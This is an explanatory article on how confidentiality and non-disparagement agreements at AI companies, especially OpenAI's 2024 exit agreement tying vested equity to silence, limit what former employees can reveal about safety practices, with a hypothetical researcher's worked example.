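# How non-disparagement agreements and NDAs shape what the public knows about AI companies

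## What AI company employees sign, and why their testimony matters

Employees of artificial intelligence companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign contracts that limit what they may say about their employer, and some of those limits last long after the job ends. Such contracts are common in the technology industry, but those at AI companies have drawn unusual attention since May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees choose between equity they had already earned and the freedom to criticise the company (excerpted in AllSides, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, 2024). These limits affect the public because much of what it knows about how AI companies make safety decisions comes from people who worked inside them.

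### From offer letter to exit

A hypothetical researcher, Lena, tests an AI company's new models for dangerous abilities before release. With her offer letter, she gets a confidentiality agreement, usually called an NDA (non-disclosure agreement). By signing it, she promises not to reveal non-public information, such as the design of an unreleased model, her own test results, or what a manager said in a launch meeting. This protects the company commercially, since a rival that learned how it trains its models could save months of work. The promise normally continues after she leaves, and it covers secret information whether that information flatters the company or embarrasses it.

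The offer also includes equity, a share in the company's value, which Lena earns gradually by staying, a process called vesting. The standard schedule, described by Walker in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, runs for four years with a one-year "cliff". Nothing vests during the first twelve months, then a quarter of the grant vests at once, and the rest follows in instalments. Companies use the cliff to avoid giving stock to people who leave quickly or prove to be poor hires, according to HR Grapevine (2025). OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested.

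Suppose Lena's grant is worth $6 million over the four years. That is a large but realistic amount, since Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's average stock-based pay at $1.5 million per employee in 2025. On the standard schedule, she gets no equity if she leaves after eleven months. If she leaves after 30 of the 48 months, $3.75 million has vested and she loses the other $2.25 million. The vested part is pay for work she has already done, which is why Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

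Equity can easily be most of what such a person owns. If Lena's salary is $300,000, equity makes up five-sixths of her yearly pay. According to Business Insider, tech employees generally accept lower starting salaries in return for a possible large gain years later, and equity is often most of their pay package. The shares may also rise in value after the company grants them. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in late 2024 to $852 billion in August 2026, although the value of each older share rose by a smaller proportion because the company issued new shares in between.

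When Lena resigns, the company may ask her to sign another document. In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, such as claims over discrimination or an unpaid bonus, and often makes other promises too. A severance agreement is a release that the company pays for, perhaps with a few months' salary. Someone who turns down ordinary severance doesn't get that payment but keeps what she had already earned.

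The attached promises may include a non-disparagement clause, in which Lena promises not to criticise the company, even when the criticism is true or rests on public facts. If the clause is mutual, the company also promises not to criticise her. Some agreements are self-concealing, meaning they forbid the signer to reveal their existence or terms. According to the Vox account quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's exit agreement was self-concealing.

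When a non-disparagement agreement conceals its own existence, outsiders have trouble interpreting a former employee's silence. She may have no complaint, or she may have one that her contract stops her from voicing. To interpret her silence, outsiders need to know whether she is bound by a non-disparagement clause, has been released from one, or never signed one. For many former employees, this isn't publicly known.

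### Confidentiality and non-disparagement compared

Journalists often use "NDA" for any contract that keeps people quiet, which hides an important difference between non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Three statements that Lena might make after leaving illustrate the difference.

| Lena's statement | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| A true remark based on public facts: "The company released the model before publishing the safety report it had promised. That was irresponsible." | No breach | Breach |
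| A secret revealed without criticism: "The next model will be ready in March." | Breach | No breach |
| A criticism that rests on internal facts: "Managers refused the safety team two more weeks of testing. That was reckless." | Breach | Breach |

Any newspaper reader could make the remark about the late safety report without risk, but Lena could not if she had signed a non-disparagement clause, even if the remark were true. The clause therefore restricts more speech than defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation.

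Lena's remark about the refused testing is the most useful to the public, since nobody outside the company could have made it. It is also the hardest for her to make legally. If the company released her from the non-disparagement clause, the confidentiality agreement would still cover what the managers did. She could say that she had lost faith in them but not why, and her listeners would have little to go on. Leaving out the word "reckless" would not help her, because the refusal itself is confidential. It might not even satisfy the non-disparagement clause, since a bare report of the refusal makes the company look bad. Real contracts differ in wording, and the law overrides both kinds of promise in some situations, such as certain reports to regulators.

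### Why earned equity is still hard to spend

The value of Lena's vested shares gives her a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and that reason lasts longer because the shares are hard to sell. A private company's shares don't trade on a public exchange, and the company commonly restricts who may buy them. Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity*, drawing on reporting by The Information, that staff may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the bill.

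Employees of a private company mainly sell their equity through tender offers, which are sales organised for shareholders. In late 2024, OpenAI arranged for about 400 current and former employees to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, according to Goldman (2024). Wilson counts at least eight OpenAI share sales in the five years to June 2026, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. In August 2026 the company itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). Some employees also find private buyers on their own.

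Much of a former employee's wealth is in company equity that she can't sell until the company next arranges a sale and lets her take part. Because she still depends on the company for this, she may hesitate to criticize it publicly even if she never signed a non-disparagement clause.

A stock-market listing gradually reduces this dependence. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. According to Fore's *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Former employees could also sell on the first day, and the remaining restrictions end in stages over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). After that, holders of vested shares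 can sell without waiting for the company to organise a sale.

Fore's average of about $44 million per employee comes from multiplying all outstanding stock options and restricted stock units (promises of shares that vest later) by $83 and dividing by some 5,300 employees, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows. The average needs some care because the stock units, about $85 billion of the total, had not yet vested, option holders must pay to turn their options into shares, and the prospectus does not give the distribution among staff, which is surely very uneven. But even a small fraction of the average would be more than most people earn in a lifetime.

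OpenAI was still private in August 2026, when its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Former employees still depended on tender offers and private buyers to sell their shares.

### What outsiders cannot read in company documents

Outsiders mostly want to know who can delay or stop the launch of a model, and whether anyone heeds staff who object on safety grounds. Safety frameworks, which twelve AI companies had published by May 2025, bear on these questions. They set out how a company will keep the severe risks of its models to an acceptable level. But Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that it often remains unclear whether companies follow them. The people who carry out a framework know whether the company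 is following it, but customers, governments, the public, and many directors and employees in other parts of the company do not.

Homewood and colleagues describe the kinds of evidence that an independent reviewer could use. Public documents and organisation charts show how a company intends to govern itself, internal reports show how it turns those intentions into procedures, and staff interviews help to show what people do in practice. A reviewer might also inspect the company's code and monitoring systems. Ordinary outsiders have the public documents and sometimes an account from a current or former employee who decides to talk, which is close to a staff interview.

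Anthropic's share offering shows what the public can and cannot learn from a detailed company document. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and other employees receive a special class of share that votes only on limited questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the full prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. These details help explain who controls the board, but voting rights do not settle what happens when someone like Lena reports, two days before a launch, that a model is not ready.

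Most shared information about AI developers' practices is what the developers choose to disclose, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a request by the state's governor. The report cites a 2024 index in which 14 developers scored an average of 31% for openness about their measures to reduce risk. It adds that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. There might then be no investigation or lawsuit to bring out the facts, and the public would depend on someone inside the company to reveal them.

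Bommasani and colleagues also point to the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with considerable accuracy while the company's public statements called such projections uncertain. The case shows that a company's publications can be a poor guide to what its staff know, though AI companies may not behave the same way.

Staff testimony can be unreliable, since one employee sees only part of a decision, may misremember it, and may hold a grudge. There are also other ways to learn what happens inside a company. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. But even a formal review depends on what employees are willing to say, and Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among its practical obstacles. Critical accounts by outsiders depend on employees even more. Nolan (2025) reported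 that *The OpenAI Files*, a 2025 compilation by two nonprofit watchdogs, drew on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. Media coverage of such companies often starts with an insider as well.

### The claim that contracts distort the record

If employees' testimony matters this much, a contract that makes it costly to give could change what the public believes. Critics say these contracts do, and their claim involves two separate effects.

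One effect of these agreements is that less criticism reaches the public. Some former employees who have something critical to say keep quiet because they signed a promise, or because they fear for their equity. Readers who assume that the published criticism is all there is will then think too well of the companies.

The other is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when what gets into the record depends on the thing being studied. According to this part of the claim, the criticism that reaches the public overrepresents people who left on bad terms or gave up money to speak. Leavers with milder or more mixed views are missing because they had less reason to give up money. Here the error could run in either direction, since the remaining critics may be angrier than their former colleagues or may have seen worse.

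Contracts might silence a representative sample of critics, which would reduce the amount of public testimony without biasing it. They might also silence only a few people who happened to hold the most balanced views, in which case the remaining testimony would be biased even though little was lost.

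## The exit agreement OpenAI tied to vested equity

The best-known contract of this kind is the exit agreement that OpenAI used until May 2024. It became public after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's work on controlling future, more powerful AI systems, resigned in the same week. Outsiders were already wondering why former employees wouldn't discuss such departures. On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Kelsey Piper, 2024) reported that the agreement's ban on criticism lasted for life, and that departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement or later broke it. Five days later, Vox published Piper's second report, with company documents and emails showing how the arrangement worked.

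### A promise made at hiring

OpenAI's employees at that time held units in a holding company rather than ordinary shares. The units entitled them to part of any future profits, and employees accepted the rules for the units when they received them.

Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a member who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If she didn't, all her units, including vested ones, were reduced to zero as of the day she left, and she had to repay any profits the company had distributed to her after that date. If an employee died, the estate had to sign the release.

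The rule let OpenAI decide what to put in a departing employee's release besides a waiver of legal claims, because the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The text describes a release covering matters up to the day of departure, so someone reading it on joining would expect a routine waiver of the right to sue over things that had happened during the job. OpenAI accepted that the release could not reduce an employee's right to have the company cover certain legal costs, their claim to some overdue payments, or their rights over events after they left, but these limits did not stop it from adding promises about speech.

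Suppose that Lena, the hypothetical safety researcher, had joined OpenAI in September 2021 and left on 1 March 2024. When she joined, she would have agreed to sign a document that she would first read two and a half years later, when she left. Her $3.75 million of vested equity would have depended on signing it.

### What the release contained

An employee who resigned would have received a letter and a contract. The letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to one departing employee includes the requirement to sign a release within 60 days among notes on final pay, health insurance and returning laptops. The contract, titled "General Release", has 25 numbered paragraphs.

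Under Paragraph 1, the only thing the employee gets in return for signing is equity that has already vested. Unlike ordinary severance pay, the $3.75 million was already Lena's, so refusing to sign would have left her poorer than if nobody had asked her to.

As its title suggests, the document includes a waiver. The employee gave up, as far as the law allowed, claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination, defamation, retaliation and whistleblowing, including claims she did not yet know she had. If Lena later learned that a manager had blocked her promotion because she had reported a safety problem, she might no longer be able to sue.

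In paragraph 14 of the exit agreement, the employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause also covers remarks about the company's directors, employees, investors and lawyers. It has no end date and no exception for true statements, and it binds only the employee.

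In the same paragraph, the employee agrees not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its current or prospective employees, founders, suppliers, vendors or investors. The scope of this non-interference clause was later disputed.

Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's own terms confidential "now and forever". The employee could show them only to a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parent or child, and OpenAI could hold the employee liable if one of those people told someone else. The list did not include colleagues facing the same decision, although an exception for collective action under US labour law might have covered some conversations with them.

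Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation, but paragraph 10 protects the "terms and monetary settlement amount" and does not mention the agreement's existence. The omission gave signers little freedom in practice, because anyone who explained her silence by saying "I have agreed not to criticise OpenAI" would have revealed a term.

Under paragraph 11, a signer who broke the agreement would owe OpenAI all the damages it suffered, without limit. If OpenAI proved the breach, it could also recover its legal costs and take back the equity. Disputes over the agreement went to an arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a judge or jury. The 2024 post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* warned that the damages from one critical blog post might exceed everything its writer owned. The wording allows that, but OpenAI would have had to show how much money the criticism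 had cost it, which would be hard. Losing the equity was the more believable threat, because its value was roughly known and OpenAI controlled it.

The agreement still allowed employees to give information to federal and state agencies, take part in their investigations, obey court orders, and exercise labour rights that a contract cannot remove. But they gave up any money that an agency might win for them, and they had to tell OpenAI's human resources department promptly about any order requiring them to speak. The agreement had no similar exception for talking to journalists or other researchers. Its wording alone does not settle whether a court would have enforced these restrictions.

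### Seven days to sign

The holding-company rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release, so Lena would have had until 30 April. But under paragraph 24 of the contract, the release became void unless she signed it within seven days of receiving it. If she received it on her last day, it would have expired on 8 March.

Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases it reviewed. One employee asked for another week to study the documents, and an OpenAI representative replied that the employee had to sign the release within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect the equity. The representative added that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

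In theory, a departing employee whose copy of the agreement had expired still had most of the 60 days left and could ask for a new one. But she would have had to trust OpenAI to send it, and a mistake could have cost her millions of dollars. A week was also little time to find a lawyer who could assess an unusual equity arrangement. The contract still required each signer to declare that she had used a lawyer or chosen not to, and that nobody had put her under duress.

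Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the letter about the 60-day deadline. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the 2023 holding-company agreement but later said he had not known about the threat to equity.

### The threat to block sales

Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents, replacing the threat that he would lose his vested units with a threat that, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale the company arranged.

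This threat was nearly as serious because OpenAI tightly controlled sales. Under the 2023 agreement, members could not transfer their units without the company's consent, and the OpenAI entity managing the holding company chose who could sell in a tender offer, how much, and at what price. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI did not let her donate her equity or give it to another employee while she waited for a chance to sell.

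If OpenAI had excluded Lena from tender offers, she would still have owned units worth $3.75 million on paper and kept her right to a share of any profits. But she could not have sold the units for cash, and according to the first page of the holding-company agreement, the company may never make a profit.

After Piper's first report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That could be true even if the company had barred a former employee from every sale. Vox asked whether OpenAI had blocked sales this way or planned to. A spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. That covers someone who had joined a competitor, but it leaves open what would happen to someone who had refused to sign. The documents show that OpenAI threatened to bar one departing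 employee from sales, but not that it carried out the threat.

OpenAI also had other powers over former employees' equity, including the right to buy back their units at fair market value whenever it chose. In May 2024, Vox put the company's value at about $80 billion, less than a tenth of its value in August 2026. A former employee forced to sell in 2024 would have missed out on that growth.

OpenAI could also remove a member, and then cancel her vested units, if it decided in good faith that her continued membership would be materially adverse to the company. Vox described this power as covering any employee the company terminated, which is broader than the wording of the 2023 agreement. Even under the narrower wording, a company might convince itself that a prominent critic's membership was harmful. Former employees told Piper they worried that OpenAI could give up one of these powers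 and still use others against them.

### Who faced the threat to equity

Kwon told staff in May 2024 that the provision had been in place since 2019. OpenAI was already asking departing employees to sign exit agreements before then, but they had less to lose. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one person who worked there in 2017 recalled having a non-disparagement agreement but no equity, because OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit. If someone who left in 2017 or 2018 has stayed quiet, the non-disparagement agreement might be the reason, but fear of losing vested equity cannot be.

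Some later employees also never signed. One who left before any equity had vested reported never having been under a non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* used an incomplete list of former staff to estimate that over 500 people may have signed. The estimate is rough because the list shows only who used to work at OpenAI. The paper also identified former employees then working in AI policy or safety evaluation, but three were removed after they reported that they had not signed.

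### How much criticism the wording covered

Lena's remark calling the company irresponsible over the late safety report would almost certainly have breached paragraph 14. It is less clear whether she would have breached it by giving only the dates of the model's release and the report. That depends largely on the phrase "reasonably calculated to harm", which the agreement does not define. If "calculated" means intended, Lena could answer that she wanted to inform customers, not to hurt OpenAI, but her motives would not help her if it means likely.

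Barnes, who had signed, remembered assuming that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI could sue her for a true statement. Another employee could read the same words and decide to say nothing.

Research raises a similar problem. Suppose Lena joins an independent testing group and publishes results in which OpenAI's model behaves more dangerously than its competitors' models. Even if her wording is neutral, the comparison could damage OpenAI's reputation. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* thought a former employee might reasonably fear that such a paper, or a policy document critical of the company's leaders, would count as disparagement.

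The post itself interpreted the agreement more broadly, as forbidding former employees to do anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. On that reading, Lena could breach it by taking a government job and supporting a rule that delayed the launch of new models, because investors might then value OpenAI less. The post therefore objected to former employees holding senior roles in AI policy and safety testing without disclosing whether they had signed it.

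Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had signed one of the agreements, argued that this reading was much too broad. He thought the non-interference clause was meant to stop departing employees from taking OpenAI's business relationships. Under his reading, Lena could support the new rule but could not persuade one of OpenAI's suppliers to leave for her next employer. He also thought that few of the people named in the post would need to disparage OpenAI as part of their jobs. One of the post's writers replied that "interference" in a contract typically means anything that disrupts or damages a business, and that the clause listed so many relationships that it seemed to cover the company's value as well. On 1 June 2024 the writers added a note about Hilton's reading, saying that they were not lawyers and were not confident he was wrong.

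Hilton's interpretation fits the contract better. The clause protects relationships with particular groups of people, and a new regulation does not obviously interfere with any of them. Paragraph 11 also gives this interpretation some support, because OpenAI lists "non-solicitation", which means not luring away staff or business partners, among the obligations set out in the agreement. The non-interference clause is the only part of the release that resembles such a promise, although the term might refer to the hiring agreement attached to the release.

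Hilton's argument helps much less if someone wants to criticise OpenAI's safety practices, because the separate ban on derogatory statements still applies even if the non-interference clause covers only business relationships. Hilton called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely. He thought enforcing one would have looked so bad that the agreements' main effect depended on how restricted each signer felt. A cautious signer would have had to allow for the broadest reading OpenAI might argue for, since she could lose all her equity if she guessed wrong.

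### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than humans.

Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he gave up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he said it was unclear how to value it. He confirmed that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 of equity he gave up. He gave the estimate in an online discussion that simeon_c had started by suggesting that funders compensate him. He added that the family was doing fine and that nobody should worry about them.

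He gave up the money because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future. He didn't yet know what he would want to say, was a little scared of media attention, and was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

Piper reported that the departing employee had to surrender his equity to leave without signing. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity, which implies that it had not taken his either. But he made his decision before the company said this publicly, when it was still telling departing employees in its own documents that they had to sign to keep their units.

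Kokotajlo took on no new obligations when he left. He had not promised to avoid criticising OpenAI, and because the secrecy clause applied only to people who signed, he could say publicly that he had turned the agreement down. He also kept any legal claims the release would have waived.

Kokotajlo was still not completely free to speak. He explained in simeon_c's discussion that he had signed something on joining OpenAI and that its confidentiality obligations still applied. Another participant had signed at least three such agreements with OpenAI, for a month of work, an event and a visit to give a talk. These agreements can cover a great deal for a full-time employee. In the exit release, OpenAI defined confidential information to include its policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and even "philosophies", along with its trade secrets. Kokotajlo never agreed to that definition,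 and the agreement he signed on joining may have been worded differently. Even so, it was much riskier for him to explain why he had lost confidence in OpenAI than to say that he had lost it.

In June 2024 he helped organise a group of current and former AI company employees who called for more freedom to raise concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from him in a news article about the group. He had said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The group wrote in its letter that agreements signed as a condition of employment prevented staff from saying more, which Platformer pointed to as a possible explanation.

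## What OpenAI's reversal released and what it left in force

OpenAI gave up most of the exit agreement within a week of Piper's first report. It promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, and five days later it released most former employees from their agreement not to criticise it. It kept their confidentiality agreements in force, so they could now give their opinion of the company but not disclose the internal facts behind that opinion.

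### From apology to release

On 18 May 2024, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and promised that it wouldn't do so if people refused to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement. He wrote that the provision allowing this should never have been in any company document and that he was embarrassed by it.

This helped people who had not yet signed more than those who had. If Lena had signed in March, she still had a lifelong duty not to disparage OpenAI, and the company could still claim damages if she broke it. Altman's promise covered people who refused to sign, but paragraph 11 of the release let OpenAI take back equity from people who signed and then broke the agreement. He also wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", which suggests he meant to rule that out too, but a cautious signer would have wanted the company to confirm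 it in writing.

The following Wednesday, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company would also remove the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and release former employees from existing clauses, except mutual ones.

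In a statement that Quartz reproduced, OpenAI said it would never take away vested equity, even from people who hadn't signed the departure documents. If Lena had left that June, then according to the company she could have refused to sign and kept her $3.75 million of equity.

### What the executives said they knew

Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had caught the provision about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay. Gizmodo, drawing on Vox's reporting, compared these accounts with the documents the executives had reportedly signed.

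Altman's signature appears three times on the April 2023 holding-company agreement, which contained the rule on cancelling vested units. Chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the rule. Even if he had read the agreement carefully, he would have learned only about the threat to equity, because the agreement left the wording of the release to the company. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the agreement without his knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

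Kwon would have found it harder to plead ignorance, because his name appears as general counsel on the OpenAI exit letter that set out the same rule, and a company's top lawyer would surely understand it. But he did not deny that the rule existed. By "catch", he may have meant that the team had only recently recognised it as a problem.

OpenAI kept using the terms after it had noticed the problem. Kwon wrote that the company noticed it in about mid-April, and OpenAI also gave the date as February. Piper published exit papers with similar terms, signed by Lightcap, from as late as 29 April.

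### What the letters gave up

OpenAI sent former employees differently worded releases, which recipients quoted or described in comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In one letter, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", a statement that covers every promise in the agreement. Someone who had worked there in 2017 received a narrower letter that released them only from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision. Barnes reported that OpenAI had informally told her by email that it would release her from the same two provisions and did not intend to enforce them in other documents she had signed.

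A release from the non-disparagement clause ends that promise for good but leaves the rest of the agreement in place. A statement that the company does not intend to enforce the agreement covers more promises, but the company's intentions can change, for instance under new management. If Lena had signed the 2024 agreement, the two wordings would have affected her promises as follows.

| Lena's promise | OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | OpenAI releases her from non-disparagement and non-solicitation only |
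|---|---|---|
| Not to disparage OpenAI | OpenAI does not plan to enforce it | The promise ends |
| Not to reveal the exit agreement's terms | OpenAI does not plan to enforce it | Still binding |
| Not to sue over past treatment | OpenAI does not plan to enforce it | Still binding |
| Not to reveal confidential information, as defined in the exit agreement | OpenAI does not plan to enforce it | Still binding |
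| Not to reveal confidential information, as promised on joining | Still binding | Still binding |

Barnes thought the legal status of her email was unclear, because paragraph 19 of the exit agreement allows changes only in writing signed by both parties. But the paragraph's next sentence covers waivers, in which one party gives up a right, and does not require the other party's signature. An email in which OpenAI gives up its right to punish criticism looks more like a waiver than a change to the contract. OpenAI would also have trouble persuading an arbitrator that a former employee owed it damages for criticism it had told her in writing she could make.

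Under the same sentence, though, when OpenAI gives up one provision, it keeps the others unless it expressly says otherwise. If OpenAI had given Lena only the narrower release, she could have criticised the company but would still have had to keep the agreement's terms secret.

When the release arrived, the person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to acknowledge it publicly but thought they were still forbidden to reveal that the non-disparagement agreement had existed. Even saying "I used to be bound, but now I'm not" would have revealed it. They stayed quiet and asked the human resources department for permission to mention the agreement, which it gave. They wondered whether they had been unusually cautious, but thought other former employees might be holding back for the same reason.

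Hilton was less hesitant. On 24 May, the day after OpenAI's message, he revealed in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement and had also promised not to disclose it. He wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

Both kinds of letter left in force the confidentiality agreement that employees signed when they started the job. Paragraphs 12 and 19 of the exit agreement treat it as a separate contract that the release doesn't affect, so it would have survived even if OpenAI had cancelled the whole exit agreement.

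### The exception for mutual clauses

OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement clauses were mutual. The standard exit agreement bound only the employee, so this exception applies to people who had other terms, most likely because they were senior enough to negotiate them. NDTV (2024) reported that Kwon repeated the exception that summer in a letter to US senators and pledged not to enforce other non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees.

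OpenAI had some reason to treat mutual clauses differently. If it released only the former employee, it would still be bound by its own promise and might be unable to answer their criticism. It could have offered to end both promises, but its public statement included no such offer.

The company did not name the people affected. Piper wrote in a comment on the canary post that they included Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leadership, some of whom had worked at OpenAI. Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered only the original group who left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. The exception therefore likely covered Anthropic's founders, but neither Piper nor Hilton produced a contract to confirm it.

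Even if the exception covers only a few people, their silence could still matter because of their roles. Sutskever, for example, played a key role when the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023.

### The non-disparagement canary

Because the exit agreement was secret, people still bound by it could not safely say so. The canary post proposed learning about them indirectly, by asking any former OpenAI employee who wasn't subject to the obligations to leave a comment or send an email. A spreadsheet recorded the answers.

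They took the idea from warrant canaries. When the US National Security Agency makes a telecommunications provider hand over customers' data, it typically forbids the provider from disclosing the demand. Some companies therefore posted notices that they had never received such a demand. If one arrived, the company could take down its notice, and readers could guess why without being told.

A former OpenAI employee's silence is strong evidence that they are still bound only if most of the people who were released have said they are free. Suppose that 500 people signed the exit agreement and OpenAI released all but 20. Before anyone speaks, a signer picked at random has a 4% chance of being bound. If half of the released people announce that they are free, 260 people remain silent, and the chance that any one of them is bound rises to about 8%. If nine in ten announce it, only 68 remain silent,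 and the chance is 29%.

Of the more than 500 people who the writers thought might have signed, only five had publicly reported being released at that point. In the example, five announcements would raise the chance that a silent person was bound from 4% to 4.04%. Besides Kokotajlo, the post listed Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger among the people who had never been bound, because they either had not signed the agreement or had not received it.

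The comparison with warrant canaries is weak for two reasons. Readers can see a company's canary disappear because the company had already published it, whereas OpenAI's former employees had made no earlier statement to withdraw. Someone might also not respond to the request because they disliked publicity or never saw it. A closer equivalent would be a dated notice on each person's own website, which they would take down if they signed a secret agreement.

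One commenter, who noted that they were not a lawyer, also pointed out a legal difference from warrant canaries. Those depend on the fact that the US government can forbid speech much more easily than it can force someone to speak, especially to lie. The commenter knew of no such limit on private contracts, so a company that had heard of the idea might require people to keep saying they were free to speak, though a court might refuse to enforce this. The commenter thought the proposal could work under OpenAI's existing agreements, because it was hard to imagine the company winning a lawsuit against someone for failing to volunteer a lie.

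### How far the release reached

The writers inferred from the small number of public reports that OpenAI had probably not sent the emails to everyone. Piper replied that she was "quite confident" the release was wide and that most recipients had not immediately commented publicly. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her that OpenAI had released them. She saw nothing that set them apart from other former employees, and many more people had since confirmed to her that they were released too.

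She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual clauses. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive it, but in every case she knew of, they could get a release by writing to human resources. She also thought it reasonably likely that someone OpenAI had refused to release would have contacted her anonymously. Leaving many people bound after promising to release them would have been unpopular, hard to hide and of little benefit to OpenAI.

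If OpenAI had released only half of its former employees, chosen at random, the chance that all six of her contacts were among them would be one in 64. If it had released nine in ten, the chance would be about 53%. Her six cases therefore make it unlikely that OpenAI released only about half, but they could easily have missed a smaller group that it did not release. Her contacts were also not a random sample, since people willing to talk to a journalist may differ from those who are not.

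The post expressed continuing concern about former employees in AI policy and safety evaluation. It argued that a promise not to criticise OpenAI should disqualify someone from most such jobs, so they had a strong reason to announce that they were free of one. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released anyone on the post's list of examples who had signed. Hilton, who had been told of his own release, suggested that some people feared other forms of retaliation or were still deciding what to say. He thought others might not want to join a public controversy, and that most were not inclined to disparage a former employer anyway.

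OpenAI probably did release the great majority of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the clauses were mutual. Piper's account is better evidence on this than the count of five, because her sources told her privately whether they had been released, while the count includes only people who wanted to announce it publicly.

### Exit terms since the reversal

OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity left open whether a critic could sell it. In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked the company to remove any other provisions that could penalise people for raising concerns, including the power to keep them out of tender offers. OpenAI repeated its promise about vested equity and said it had updated its documents, but it did not answer the question about tender offers. Former employees took part in the SoftBank sale in late 2024 and the company's buyback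 in August 2026, so OpenAI did not exclude them as a group, but this doesn't show how it would treat a prominent critic.

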